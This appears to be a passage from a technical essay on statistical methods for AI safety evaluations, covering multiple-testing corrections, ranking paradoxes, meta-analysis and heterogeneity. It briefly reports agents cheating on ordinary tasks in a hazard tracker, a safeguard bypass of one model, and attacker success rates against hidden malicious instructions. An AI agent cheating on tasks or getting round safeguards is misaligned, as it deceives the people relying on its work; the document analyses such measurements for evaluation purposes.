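The any-failure rule caught the assumed difference far more often than the other two counts, but its false alarms grow with the number of tests. If 40 independent tests each have a 5% chance of flagging a safe model, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.95⁴⁰ = 87%

A developer who followed this rule would hold nearly every safe model, or would soon learn to explain failures away.

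Tests like those in the eight-test example have a lower false-alarm rate of 2.5%, because half of the chance results that reach significance favour the new model. With 40 such tests, there is still a 64% chance that at least one would flag a model that was no worse than its predecessor.

Statisticians correct for multiple testing by requiring stronger evidence from each test. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 40 tests, a result is significant only if its p-value is below 0.05/40 = 0.00125, and the chance of at least one false alarm about the new model falls from 64% to 2.5%.

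This protection makes the tests more likely to miss real dangers. Suppose only one of the 40 tests covers a particular harm, and the new model's odds of causing it are double its predecessor's. Without a correction, the test has a 41% chance of detecting the increase. A Bonferroni correction for eight tests would cut the chance to 16%, and a correction for 40 would cut it to 7%.

The correction also makes each result depend on how many other tests the developer ran. Test G has a p-value of 0.006, so it counts as a failure after correction for eight tests, when the threshold is 0.00625, but not after correction for 40. A developer could turn G into a pass by adding 32 tests that the model was sure to pass. To prevent this, evaluators need to fix the list of tests beforehand and correct only across tests that address the same question.

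Less strict corrections recover some of the lost power. In Holm's method, the evaluator compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/40, the next with 0.05/39 and so on, stopping at the first that exceeds its threshold. This gives the same protection as Bonferroni and never detects fewer differences, but it helps little if only one or two tests show real differences. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged results that are false alarms. It suits a search through thousands of genes, where researchers can tolerate a few false leads.

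Song and Tseng note that the Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee holds when the comparisons are independent or positively dependent. The stricter Benjamini–Yekutieli version covers more general kinds of dependence. In their simulation, it kept the false discovery rate at about 0.4%, against an allowed 5%, and detected 540 genes, while Benjamini–Hochberg detected 618.

An evaluator who can run more trials can do better by repeating any failed test on a larger scale. Suppose a failure counts only if the new model is significantly worse both in the original test and in an independent repeat with four times as many runs. Each test's false-alarm rate is then 0.025 × 0.025, or one in 1,600, the same as under the Bonferroni correction for 40 tests. But the chance of catching a doubling of the odds is 38%, compared with 7% under the correction. This takes little extra work, because on average only one of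 the 40 tests would need repeating for a model no worse than its predecessor. Repeating a test removes only chance error, so a faulty grader would produce the same false alarm twice.

### Ranking models by their wins

Evaluators who compare several models often count wins across tests. HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), a large collection of benchmarks, has ranked models by win rate, how often a model beats a randomly chosen rival on a randomly chosen task. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) analyses such rankings as elections, with models as candidates and tasks as voters.

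One of their examples has three models and nine tasks, to which they then add a fourth model, D.

| Tasks | Best to worst at first | Best to worst after adding D |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | A, B, C | A, B, D, C |
| 5 to 7 | B, C, A | B, D, C, A |
| 8 and 9 | C, A, B | C, A, B, D |

At first A and B tie with ten wins each, and C has seven. Then model D is added, which loses to B on all nine tasks but beats A on three. B gains nine wins and A gains six, so B moves ahead even though A and B performed the same as before.

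Counting wins between each pair separately would avoid this, because a comparison of A with B then doesn't involve D, as *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) points out. But in this example A beats B on six tasks, B beats C on seven and C beats A on five, so no consistent ranking exists. Condorcet also described such cycles. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that if a method of combining rankings of three or more candidates always produces a consistent ranking, respects unanimous preferences and lets no single voter decide everything, then the order of two candidates must sometimes depend on a third.

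Zhang and Hardt also measured how much they could disturb existing rankings with changes that should not matter. For seven benchmark collections that average scores, they replaced some of the correct answers with random ones, which shrinks the differences between models without changing their expected order on any task. For eleven that use win rates, they added weaker models. In both groups, collections whose tasks ranked models more differently were easier to disturb, with correlations of 0.96 for averages and 0.61 for win rates. In more than half of the win-rate collections, adding weaker models could move a leading model by at least half the length of the list of leaders. These are deliberate worst cases, so ordinary additions would usually change the rankings less.

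This is awkward for safety evaluation, where developers want diverse tests because the harms are diverse. Desai and colleagues found that even safety benchmarks with the same label often rank models differently, so an overall safety ranking could easily depend on which other models the evaluator included in the comparison.

Later work is somewhat more encouraging. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) treated measures such as accuracy, speed and output length as the voters, and found cycles in 51 of a benchmark's 57 academic subjects. Yet for sets of three to five models, majority comparisons gave a consistent ranking in 94% of cases. The ranking was always consistent with three measures of accuracy, but only 81% of the time with one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency. Consistency is therefore most likely when the measures capture nearly the same thing, in which case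 a single ranking leaves out little.

Gordienko and colleagues suggest that if the comparisons form a cycle, evaluators check whether one model still beats every other. If none does, evaluators can report the smallest group in which every model beats all the models outside the group. Cycles cannot arise when a developer compares only a new model and its predecessor.

### When a count is appropriate

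Cochrane's handbook rejects counting significant results but accepts counting how many effects go in each direction when studies report only the direction, or when their measures of effect are inconsistent. An evaluator would face the same situation if a developer reported only whether a model did better or worse than its predecessor on each test. McKenzie and Brennan advise classifying results by direction alone and reporting any available effect sizes beside the count. They also warn against subjective rules, such as counting a result as beneficial if it is significant or, when significance is unreported, if the effect exceeds 10%.

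Each study should contribute only one result to a count. In the handbook's invented example about maternity care, 15 trials report 32 measures of satisfaction, with up to 11 in one trial, and the reviewers choose one measure from each trial by rules they set in advance. OpenAI's hacking problems with a planted target, which served as tests of three different behaviours, should likewise contribute only one result to any single count.

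If p-values are available, combining them is more powerful than counting directions. Fisher's method adds up the logarithms of the p-values and compares the total with what chance would produce. In an example from Song and Tseng, five studies each have a p-value of 0.1, so none is significant alone, but their combined p-value is 0.01. For the eight-test example, Fisher's method gives about 0.00003, compared with 0.29 from the sign test. This result is strong evidence that the new model is worse on at least one test, but it doesn't show on how many or by how much. Much of the evidence comes from test H alone.

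Sometimes the studies are too different for any of these methods. In *EvalSafetyGap*, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) reviewed 373 studies of AI evaluation and safety using structured comparison instead of vote counting. They asked whether several studies found the same problem under comparable conditions, and which differences in method might explain disagreements. They also recommend reporting capability, robustness and governance separately, because a single safety score would hide the differences between them.

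An any-failure rule is appropriate when tests cover separate hazards and a good result on one cannot make up for a failure on another. If a model gives novices meaningful help with biological weapons, its care with users' purchases does not reduce that danger. Song and Tseng make a similar distinction in genetics. Researchers who expect a gene to behave differently in blood and in other tissue may want to detect a change in either, while researchers combining similar studies usually look for a change that appears in most of them.

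The developer can set a separate standard for each hazard and hold the release if the model fails any of them. The acceptable false-alarm rate for each hazard should depend on how bad the harm would be, and adding tests of office work should not make the standard for biological weapons more lenient. Some failures need no statistical correction. For example, AISI's bypass of GPT-5.5's safeguards was real no matter how many other attacks its experts had tried.

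## Averaging effect sizes across tests

Unlike counting results, averaging effect sizes takes into account the size and precision of each result. Medical statisticians call this meta-analysis. Evaluators convert each result to a common scale, give more precise results more weight, and calculate an average with its own standard error. They should do this only if the tests measure versions of the same thing, because otherwise the average is meaningless.

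### Putting unlike scores on one scale

The simplest common scale is the risk difference, which is one model's failure rate minus the other's. In OpenAI's office tasks without a confirmation policy, Astra's rate was 3.4% and Sol's was 18.8%, a risk difference of −15.4 percentage points. Risk differences are easy to understand, and evaluators can calculate them even if a model never fails. But an evaluator who averages them to estimate one effect assumes that changing models shifts the failure rate by the same number of points on every test. This can't be true when the rates vary widely, because a failure rate of 1% can't fall by 15 points.

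Averaging log odds ratios assumes that changing models multiplies the odds of failure by the same factor on every test. Doubling the odds raises a 1% failure rate to 2% and a 40% failure rate to 57%. This assumption is often more plausible when some tests are much harder than others.

Some tests produce ratings instead of failures, such as a harmfulness score from 0 to 4. For these, evaluators can use a standardised difference, which is the gap between the two models' average ratings divided by the standard deviation (the typical distance of one rating from the average). If the averages differ by 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.8, the standardised difference is 0.25. This makes tests with different rating scales comparable if a standard deviation means about the same thing on each. But a test made up of similar tasks tends to have a smaller standard deviation than a varied one, so the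 same gap gives a larger standardised difference.

To combine ratings with failure rates, statisticians multiply the standardised difference by π/√3, or about 1.81, to approximate a log odds ratio. Here 0.25 becomes 0.45. The conversion assumes that a response counts as a failure when its harm exceeds a fixed threshold, and that harm follows a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve, with the same spread for both models. If the new model is usually harmless but occasionally very harmful, its spread will be wider than its predecessor's, and the conversion could badly understate its odds of a serious failure.

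### Weighting by precision

In inverse-variance pooling, each test's weight is one divided by the square of its standard error. For estimates *y* with standard errors *s*:

weight *w* = 1/*s*²

pooled estimate = sum of (*w* × *y*) / sum of *w*

pooled standard error = 1/√(sum of *w*)

In the invented eight-test example, every test has a standard error of 0.40 and therefore a weight of 1/0.16 = 6.25. The weights are equal and sum to 50, so the pooled estimate is the plain average, 3.6/8 = 0.45, and its standard error is 1/√50 = 0.14. The 95% interval runs from 0.17 to 0.73. Converted to an odds ratio, the estimate means the new model's odds of failure are 1.57 times its predecessor's, with an interval of 1.19 to 2.07. If the predecessor failed 2% of the time in some use, the new model would fail about 3.1% of the time, with a range of 2.4% to 4.1%.

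The average is 3.2 standard errors from zero, and a difference this large would arise by chance only about 0.15% of the time if the models were equally safe. Two significant results in eight had given the opposite impression. Tests D, E and F are not significant individually, but their average is, at 0.53 with a standard error of 0.23. Pooling also counts tests A and B, which favour the new model and lower the average. Without them it would be 0.73.

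This calculation assumes that the eight tests have independent errors and estimate one true effect, whereas a random-effects model lets the true effect vary from test to test. If the tests don't share one true effect, precision can be a poor basis for weighting them. A precise medical trial has usually enrolled many patients at great expense, but an AI developer can often make a test more precise by leaving it running overnight. If test A had four times as many runs and the same result, its standard error would halve and its weight would quadruple. The pooled log odds ratio would fall from 0.45 to 0.16, and its interval would include zero. This change is correct if test A measures the same effect as the others. If it measures a different behaviour, which behaviour dominates the average depends on the developer's computing budget.

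The choice of scale affects the weights too. Suppose a new model and its predecessor take two tests with 200 runs each:

| Test | Predecessor's failures | New model's failures | Risk difference | Log odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures are rare | 2 | 8 | +3 points | +1.42 |
| Failures are common | 80 | 70 | −5 points | −0.21 |

When the effect sizes are averaged with precision weights, the mean risk difference is about +2 percentage points, so the new model looks worse, but the mean log odds ratio is −0.11, so its odds of failure look about 10% lower. Neither average is statistically significant, but they have opposite signs because they weight the tests differently. When failures are rare, a test measures the risk difference precisely and the log odds ratio imprecisely, so the rare-failure test gets most of the weight in the risk difference average and very little in the log odds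 ratio average.

Pooling also depends on each test's standard error, which can be wrong when another language model, the judge, grades the answers. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) simulated comparisons graded this way and found that statistical tests run directly on the judge's scores produce too many false positives. For many measures of agreement on numerical scores, the risk was greatest when the judge agreed almost perfectly with human raters, which is when researchers are most likely to trust it. Arawjo recommends prediction-powered inference, in which people label a small sample of the answers and the evaluator uses their labels to estimate and correct the judge's bias. The accompanying software does not report corrected statistics when there are fewer than 15 human labels.

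An uncorrected bias matters more after pooling. If the same judge shifted all eight log odds ratios by 0.2, the shift would be half a standard error in each test but 1.4 standard errors in the average.

### When a model never fails

If a model never fails a test, its odds of failure are zero, and the logarithm of zero is undefined. A common fix is to add 0.5 to all four counts. Suppose the new model failed in 0 of 200 runs and its predecessor in 6 of 200. Adding 0.5 gives a log odds ratio of −2.6 with a standard error of 1.5. Adding 0.1 instead gives −4.1 with a standard error of 3.2, so the estimate depends heavily on an arbitrary choice. The Mantel–Haenszel method usually avoids the problem by adding up suitable products of the counts across all the tests before dividing. If neither model fails, the test gives no information about the odds ratio, but it still limits how high each model's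 failure rate could be.

That limit is the 3/*n* rule from earlier. It comes from the chance of no failures in *n* independent runs, (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the failure rate. The upper 95% bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. For 300 runs:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 1%

If the grader recognises only half of all failures, the bound doubles to 2%.

Suppose the model passes eight such tests, for 2,400 runs in total. If its failure rate is the same on all eight, the bound falls to 0.125%. But a model that fails 1% of the time in one test's setting and never in the other seven would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 2,400 runs, so the bound for any one setting remains 1%. The 0.125% bound applies to the average rate across the eight settings, each counted equally. If half of the model's real use resembled the setting where it fails, its failure rate in use would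 be 0.5%, four times the 0.125% bound.

### One scale for models and benchmarks

Pooling works for two models that took the same tests. Developers who want to compare many models over several years have a harder problem, because benchmarks saturate and researchers replace them, so an old model and a new one may have few tests in common. A latent-ability index solves this by estimating one hidden number for each model from whichever tests it took. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built one for general capability using this equation:

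score = σ(α × (*C* − *D*)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

*C* is the model's capability and *D* is the benchmark's difficulty. The function σ turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%, and a model whose capability equals the difficulty is expected to score 50%. When the benchmark's tasks are similar in difficulty, the slope α is large and scores rise quickly once models become good enough.

The equation implies that the log odds ratio of success between two models on any benchmark equals the benchmark's slope, α, times the gap in the models' capabilities. Common-effect pooling requires the log odds ratio to be the same on every test. This index lets the ratio vary with the slope but requires a single capability gap across all tests.

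Ho and colleagues collected 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks because the method needs overlap to connect benchmarks. They then fitted the capabilities, difficulties and slopes by minimising the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty for extreme values.

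Many solutions fit equally well. For example, adding 1 to every capability and difficulty changes no prediction. The researchers therefore fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, has a capability of 2.65. The equation predicts that they score 83% and 93% on WinoGrande. The gap would be much wider on a harder benchmark with a steeper slope. With a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, the predicted scores would be 23% and 88%.

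The index predicts individual scores fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it explained 81% of the variation on average. METR estimates how long a task, measured in human working time, each model can complete. The index explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of those estimates, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 single benchmarks with enough data.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on a coding benchmark, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on one that includes images. The index therefore measures what the chosen benchmarks have in common, and those lean towards mathematics and reasoning. The choice of benchmarks also affects the weights arbitrarily, because splitting one into two similar halves roughly doubles its influence.

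A capability index could help a developer decide when a model needs fuller safety testing. In simulations with moderate noise, Ho and colleagues could detect a doubling in the pace of progress within two to three months. But their method raised false alarms in 38% of simulations with no acceleration, so they suggest using it to prompt further investigation.

An index of this kind would probably work less well for safety. It relies on benchmarks ranking models in broadly similar ways, and Desai and colleagues found that safety benchmarks often do not. Each model would still get a score, but that score would predict little about how the model would do on another safety test.

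### Plain averages and composite scores

Many published safety scores are plain averages, with no weighting by precision and no model of difficulty. *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (Contreras, 2025) tested 20 commercial models in ten domains, including self-harm, misinformation and privacy. Each domain had 25 prompts designed to provoke unsafe answers, and a language model graded the responses. After removing 24 prompts that the grader scored inconsistently, Contreras averaged each model's ten domain scores. The overall mean safe-response rate was 73.2%.

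Claude Haiku 3.5 had the highest average, 86.2%, but gave safe responses to only 45.5% of the prompts about privacy and impersonation. If it had failed every one of those prompts, its average would have been about 81.7%, and it would still have ranked sixth of the 20. A single domain can lower an average over ten domains by at most ten points, so the average cannot show a complete failure in one domain.

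In a composite score with equal weights, ten more points on misinformation offset ten fewer on self-harm, whether or not anyone intended this. Ranking models by their worst domain prevents such offsetting, but the worst score is noisier. Under this ranking, Grok 3 rises from thirteenth place to a tie for second, with 40.9%, but only one response separates it from Claude Haiku 3.5. Each model's lowest score comes from a domain with just 22 prompts, so its standard error is about 11 points.

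Contreras also tested whether the averages differed by more than chance. No pair of models differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons, even though the highest and lowest averages were 34 points apart. Contreras attributes this to having only ten domain scores per model. The analysis treated the large differences between domains as noise, which is appropriate for comparing the models on safety domains in general. For these ten domains alone, the relevant uncertainty comes from the 226 remaining prompts. If those prompts are independent, the gap between the top and bottom models has a standard error of about four points and is very unlikely to be chance.

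Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, averages more narrowly. It reports separate results for its 17 benchmarks, one of which measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Keeping the benchmarks separate matters because models rank differently on different benchmarks. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, notes that the seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, while Google's newest models were among the strongest against hidden malicious instructions.

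Even a mean over one behaviour can hide how that behaviour is spread across scenarios. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, and Faisal gives an interval of 1.2% to 7.8%. A model could reach about that figure by cheating occasionally in every scenario, or by cheating every time in one of the 25 scenarios and almost never in the others. A developer might be able to block the one bad scenario before release, but occasional cheating everywhere would be much harder to prevent. The results for each scenario would show which pattern occurred.

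### When to refuse to pool

Evaluators should not pool results that measure different things. Gray Swan estimated that attackers given 15 attempts per scenario would succeed 8.5% of the time against GPT-6 Astra. If the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, that would correspond to about 0.6% per attempt. The tracker's benchmarks for chemical and biological misuse report the chance of success in one attempt. Averaging a 15-attempt rate with a one-attempt rate would produce a number that describes neither kind of attacker.

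Ulurmak and Kurban declined to calculate a pooled effect for this reason. The studies they reviewed used different benchmarks, graders and threat models (assumptions about who attacks and how). They also avoided comparing numbers across papers when a difference in method changed what was being estimated. When a paper left out details of its method, they kept only a narrower qualitative claim.

Evaluators also should not pool tests of separate hazards, because a good score on one could offset a disastrous score on another. If a decision-maker insists on one number, the evaluator can estimate the expected harm from each hazard in a common unit and add up the results. This still lets a small harm offset a large one, but it shows how the harms are weighed against each other, and a critic can reject that weighting.

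### Stegenga's objection

Evaluators who pool results still have to choose the tests, the scale, the weights and the corrections for bias. The philosopher Jacob Stegenga argued in *Is Meta-Analysis the Platinum Standard of Evidence?* (2011) that such choices let personal judgment strongly influence the answer, and that different meta-analyses of the same evidence can reach contradictory conclusions. The two tests whose average changed direction with the scale are a small example. A pooled interval accounts for chance error but not for the effect of these choices, so it can make a disputable result look settled.

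Defenders of meta-analysis can reply that evaluators are able to fix their choices in advance and publish a sensitivity analysis. For the eight-test example, a plan might specify these four analyses:

| Analysis | Average log odds ratio | Odds ratio | 95% interval for the odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight tests | 0.45 | 1.57 | 1.19 to 2.07 |
| Test H corrected for its grader's bias, as illustrated earlier | 0.34 | 1.40 | 1.06 to 1.87 |
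| Without test H | 0.29 | 1.33 | 0.99 to 1.79 |
| Without tests G and H | 0.15 | 1.16 | 0.84 to 1.60 |

The new model looks worse in all four, but only two of the intervals exclude an odds ratio of 1 (equal odds). If a developer had planned to hold the release when the interval lay entirely above 1, the decision would depend on test H. The developer could have people regrade that test's results or repeat it with more runs before deciding.

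This reply answers only part of the objection, because a developer who writes the plan after watching a model throughout training may know which plan will produce a favourable answer. Having an outside evaluator write it would reduce that risk. Stegenga preferred an older approach, associated with the epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill, in which researchers weigh several kinds of evidence and reasoning side by side. That approach can use evidence that no formula could average, but it involves at least as much judgment, and a critic who disagrees with the conclusion can't test it by redoing a calculation.

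## When tests disagree: modelling the differences

The pooled log odds ratio of 0.45 in the eight-test example is based on the assumption that all eight tests estimate one true effect, but their results make this hard to believe. In test A the new model's odds of failure were about half its predecessor's, while in test H they were five times as high. Heterogeneity is the part of such disagreement that chance error does not explain. Medical reviewers have often ignored it. *Interpretation of random effects meta-analyses* (2011) found potentially moderate or large heterogeneity in 26 of 31 Cochrane reviews that did not allow for varying effects. Ignoring heterogeneity makes the interval around the average too narrow, and can wrongly suggest that the effect is the same everywhere.

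### Giving each test its own true effect

In a random-effects model, each test has its own true effect, and these true effects come from one distribution. Cochrane's *Introduction to new random effects methods in RevMan* writes the model as

*yᵢ* = μ + *uᵢ* + εᵢ

Here *yᵢ* is the result of test *i* and μ (mu) is the average true effect. The term *uᵢ* is the difference between this test's true effect and the average, and εᵢ is chance error. The differences usually follow a normal distribution with variance τ² (tau squared). Its square root, τ, is the typical size of these differences. If τ is zero, every test has the same true effect and the model reduces to common-effect pooling.

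To see whether the results vary more than chance allows, statisticians calculate Q. They take each result's distance from the pooled average, square it, divide by the squared standard error and add up the answers. In the eight-test example the squared distances total 3.46, so

Q = 3.46 / 0.40² = 21.6

If all the tests shared one true effect, Q would average 7, its degrees of freedom (the number of tests minus one). A value of 21.6 or more would then occur only about 0.3% of the time.

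I² (I squared) expresses the excess as a share of the total:

I² = (Q − 7) / Q = 68%

About two-thirds of the variation between the results therefore reflects real differences, and the rest is chance. When every test has the same standard error, we can estimate τ² by subtracting the variance due to chance from the variance of the results. The eight results have a variance of 3.46/7 = 0.49, and chance error accounts for 0.40² = 0.16 of it. This leaves 0.33 as the estimate of τ², so τ is about 0.58.

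I² depends on how precise the tests are as well as how much their effects vary, though people often read it as a measure of variation alone. With the same τ² of 0.33, I² would be about 34% if each test had a standard error of 0.80, and 89% if each had a standard error of 0.20. A developer could raise I² just by running every test for longer. For a decision about release, τ is more useful because it is on the same scale as the effects.

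### What happens to the average

The average of the eight tests stays at 0.45, but its standard error rises from 0.14 to √(0.49/8) = 0.25. The 95% interval, which ran from 0.17 to 0.73, now runs from −0.04 to 0.94 and includes zero. This interval treats τ² as known, although it is an estimate. The Hartung–Knapp correction accounts for this, mainly by replacing the usual multiplier of 1.96 with a larger one from the t distribution, here 2.36. The interval then runs from −0.14 to 1.04.

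*Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses* (Deeks, Higgins and colleagues, 2026) points out that a common-effect result can be meaningful even if the true effects differ. Here, the narrower, common-effect interval describes the average over these eight tests, and the new model was clearly worse on that average. The random-effects interval describes the average over all the settings that the tests represent, and eight tests are too few to establish that the new model is worse on average across those settings.

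The random-effects model also changes each test's weight to 1/(*s*² + τ²), so a very precise test can no longer dominate. Quadrupling test A's runs cut the common-effect average to 0.16, but it would cut the random-effects average only to 0.42. The developer's computing budget therefore matters much less. However, small, hasty tests gain influence, and if they are also the most biased, the average gets worse.

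### Predicting the effect in a new setting

A developer releasing a model usually wants to know what will happen in a setting that nobody tested. A prediction interval gives the range in which the true effect in one new, similar setting is likely to lie. A common formula is

μ ± *t* × √(τ² + SE²)

where SE is the standard error of the average and *t* comes from the t distribution with *k* − 2 degrees of freedom, *k* being the number of tests. With eight tests, *t* is 2.45, so the interval is

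0.45 ± 2.45 × √(0.33 + 0.06) = −1.09 to 1.99

In a new setting, the new model's odds of failure could therefore be from a third of its predecessor's to about seven times as high. On the same assumptions, there is about a 36% chance that the odds would more than double and about a 25% chance that the new model would be safer than its predecessor.

If a model has many different uses, this spread can matter more than the average. Suppose the average log odds ratio were zero, so the two models were equally safe in a typical setting. With a τ of 0.58, the new model would still more than double the odds of failure in about 12% of settings. Users in those settings would get no benefit from its better behaviour elsewhere.

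The spread also raises the total number of failures, because large increases add more failures than equally large decreases remove. If failures are rare and the predecessor fails equally often everywhere, the new model's failures across many settings rise by a factor of about

e^(μ + τ²/2) = e^(0.45 + 0.17) = 1.85

which is an increase of 85%, compared with the 57% that the average log odds ratio suggests. A developer who knows which settings are worst can restrict the model there. If the developer knows only the average, the choice is between releasing the model everywhere and holding it back everywhere.

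### Settings unlike the tests

The prediction interval is valid only for settings that resemble the ones tested. The formula treats the eight tests as random draws from a population of settings, but evaluators choose tests because they are cheap to run, familiar or already written. If all eight involve short conversations, the interval does not apply to an agent that runs for days.

*Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) shows how large this gap can be. To study how models handle risk, it asked them to choose between a sure amount and a gamble with even odds, and found the sure amount at which each model switched. Eight of the 21 conditions were abstract games played for tokens. The other 13 were realistic scenarios, such as investing teachers' pensions or deciding how much autonomy an AI system should accept. The study compared each answer with the model's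 treatment of a purely numerical gamble of the same size and spread.

Claude Opus 5 stayed close to its numerical baseline in all eight token games but became more cautious in nine of the thirteen realistic scenarios. An evaluator who had run only the token games would have seen almost no heterogeneity and calculated a narrow prediction interval that probably missed the results of most of the realistic scenarios. Other models varied much less. Claude Sonnet 5 did not shift significantly in any condition, and GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro shifted only when investing pensions.

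This variation isn't always a fault, since users may want a model to be more cautious with pensions than with tokens. But it makes the model harder to predict, and Mikaelson and colleagues warn against relying on a model's average answer if its attitude to risk changes between domains. They also caution that a model's answers about gambles may not predict what it does as an agent.

### Opposite effects under one average

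Sometimes tests disagree because an effect changes direction. In *In-Context Examples Suppress Scientific Knowledge Recall in LLMs*, Jang, Park and colleagues (2026) studied how adding ten solved examples to a prompt, each giving only the inputs and the answer, changes accuracy. They tested GPT-5.2 on 60 scientific tasks, twelve in each of five domains, and ran each task 50 times with the examples and 50 times without. Overall accuracy fell only slightly with the examples, from 73.2% to 71.8%.

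This average combined large effects in opposite directions. In a random-effects analysis that treated each task as a study, the examples lowered accuracy in economics by 12.8 percentage points (95% interval 6.6 to 19.0) and raised it in geoscience by 13.1 points (1.0 to 25.2). The effects went in the same directions in three other models. Dropping the two most extreme tasks in each domain reduced the simple average gain in geoscience from 13.3 points to 4.6, so its size depended heavily on a few tasks.

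Jang and colleagues attribute the difference to how reliable GPT-5.2's remembered formulas were in each domain. In both, the examples made the model about 20 percentage points less likely to derive its answer purely from a remembered formula. These formulas had worked 88% of the time in economics, so relying on them less did harm. They had worked only 54% of the time in geoscience, where the model often applied the right law with the wrong convention, and the examples showed it the right one.

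Heterogeneity remained high after splitting the tasks by domain, with an I² of 91% within economics and 95% within geoscience. The change on individual geoscience tasks ranged from a loss of 24 points to a gain of 74. A rough prediction interval for another geoscience task, calculated from the published figures, runs from a loss of about 35 points to a gain of about 61. An evaluator who adds examples to a capability test to draw out a model's full ability therefore cannot assume that the examples will help on a given task, even in a domain where they help on average.

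### Explaining differences with meta-regression

Meta-regression looks for features of the tests that predict their results. It adds a feature *x* to the random-effects model:

*yᵢ* = *a* + *b* × *xᵢ* + *uᵢ* + εᵢ

The coefficient *b* is the change in the effect when *x* rises by one, and τ² now measures only the differences that *x* does not explain.

In the eight-test example, suppose that tests D, F, G and H let the models use tools, while A, B, C and E were conversations. With *x* set to 1 for tools and 0 for conversation, the average log odds ratio is −0.05 in conversation and 0.95 with tools, so *b* is 1.00 (95% interval 0.15 to 1.85). The estimate of τ² falls from 0.33 to 0.08. This finding would be useful because the developer could release the model for conversation and hold back the tools.

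It would also be fragile. There are 35 ways to divide eight tests into two groups of four, and two of them give a significant difference with these results, so an evaluator who looked for a pattern after seeing the results could find one. Even if the evaluator chooses the features in advance, testing each one adds another chance of a false alarm. A common rule of thumb is to have at least ten studies for each feature, and Deeks and colleagues say that most Cochrane reviews have too few studies to investigate the causes of heterogeneity reliably.

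More tests would not solve every problem, because test features tend to occur together. If the tests with tools are also newer, harder or graded by a different model, meta-regression cannot separate the effects of these differences. The evaluator can measure the effect of tools by running the same tasks with and without them. OpenAI made a similar comparison when it ran its office tasks with and without a confirmation policy.

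Researchers can also vary a numerical feature deliberately. Mikaelson and colleagues raised the expected value of a gamble from $10 to $10 million and kept everything else in proportion. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash would give up about 5% of the expected value to avoid the risk when it was $10, and about 15% when it was $10 million. Because only the scale changed, the researchers could attribute the trend to the stakes. Anyone who tested these models only with small sums would have underestimated their risk aversion with large ones.

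### Partial pooling

An evaluator may also want a better estimate for one particular test. Test H's log odds ratio of 1.6 is the highest of eight, so chance probably pushed it up. Partial pooling moves each result towards the average, by more if the test is imprecise:

adjusted effect = μ + (*y* − μ) × τ² / (τ² + *s*²)

With τ² at 0.33 and a standard error of 0.40, each result keeps 68% of its distance from the average. Test H falls from 1.6 to 1.23, and test A rises from −0.6 to −0.26. If test H had a quarter as many runs, its standard error would be 0.80 and its adjusted effect would be about 0.84.

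This adjustment reduces the typical error across a group of related tests, but it can dangerously distort the result of any one of them. It assumes that, before seeing the results, the evaluator had no reason to expect test H to differ from the others. If H is the only test of a separate hazard, the other seven provide little evidence about that hazard, and moving H's result towards theirs would weaken a real warning.

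Hierarchical Bayesian models apply partial pooling at several levels at once. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents such a framework from AISI. In evaluation results, repeated answers are nested within questions, questions within benchmarks, and benchmarks within domains such as coding. The framework estimates all the levels together, so a low score on one reasoning benchmark slightly lowers the estimate for another.

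In their simplest example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. The researchers model the number of correct answers in each domain with a binomial distribution, which assumes that the model passes or fails each question independently at a fixed rate. Each domain's log odds of a correct answer come from a normal distribution shared by both domains. As in any Bayesian model, the researchers also specify priors, which describe how plausible each value is before they see the data. The prior for the overall average log odds is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which puts the typical success rate between about 12% and 88% with 95% probability.

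The model estimated accuracy at 47% in coding (95% interval 44% to 49%) and 84% in reasoning (83% to 85%). It placed overall performance about halfway between them. A simple average over all the questions would have been about 78%, because there were five times as many reasoning questions as coding ones. Which figure is better depends on whether the claim weights the two domains equally or by their number of questions.

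Agent tasks that are expensive to run need a further adjustment. Luettgau and colleagues analysed 11,650 attempts by four models on GAIA, a benchmark of 165 such tasks, and found that a model usually passed or failed a given task every time. A statistical model that gave each task its own success rate fitted this pattern better than one that did not. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) uses a related method, and its estimates from five trials per task closely tracked results from 80.

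Luettgau and colleagues treat two models as equivalent if the narrower of their intervals lies entirely inside the wider one, a rule that is risky for safety work. Suppose a predecessor fails in 100 of 2,000 runs, so its failure rate is close to 5%, and a new model fails in 2 of 20. The new model's interval is wide enough to contain the predecessor's, so they would count as equivalent, even though the new model's true failure rate could be 25%. It would be safer to set the largest acceptable increase in failure rate in advance and require the whole interval for the difference to lie below it.

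### The same questions or new ones

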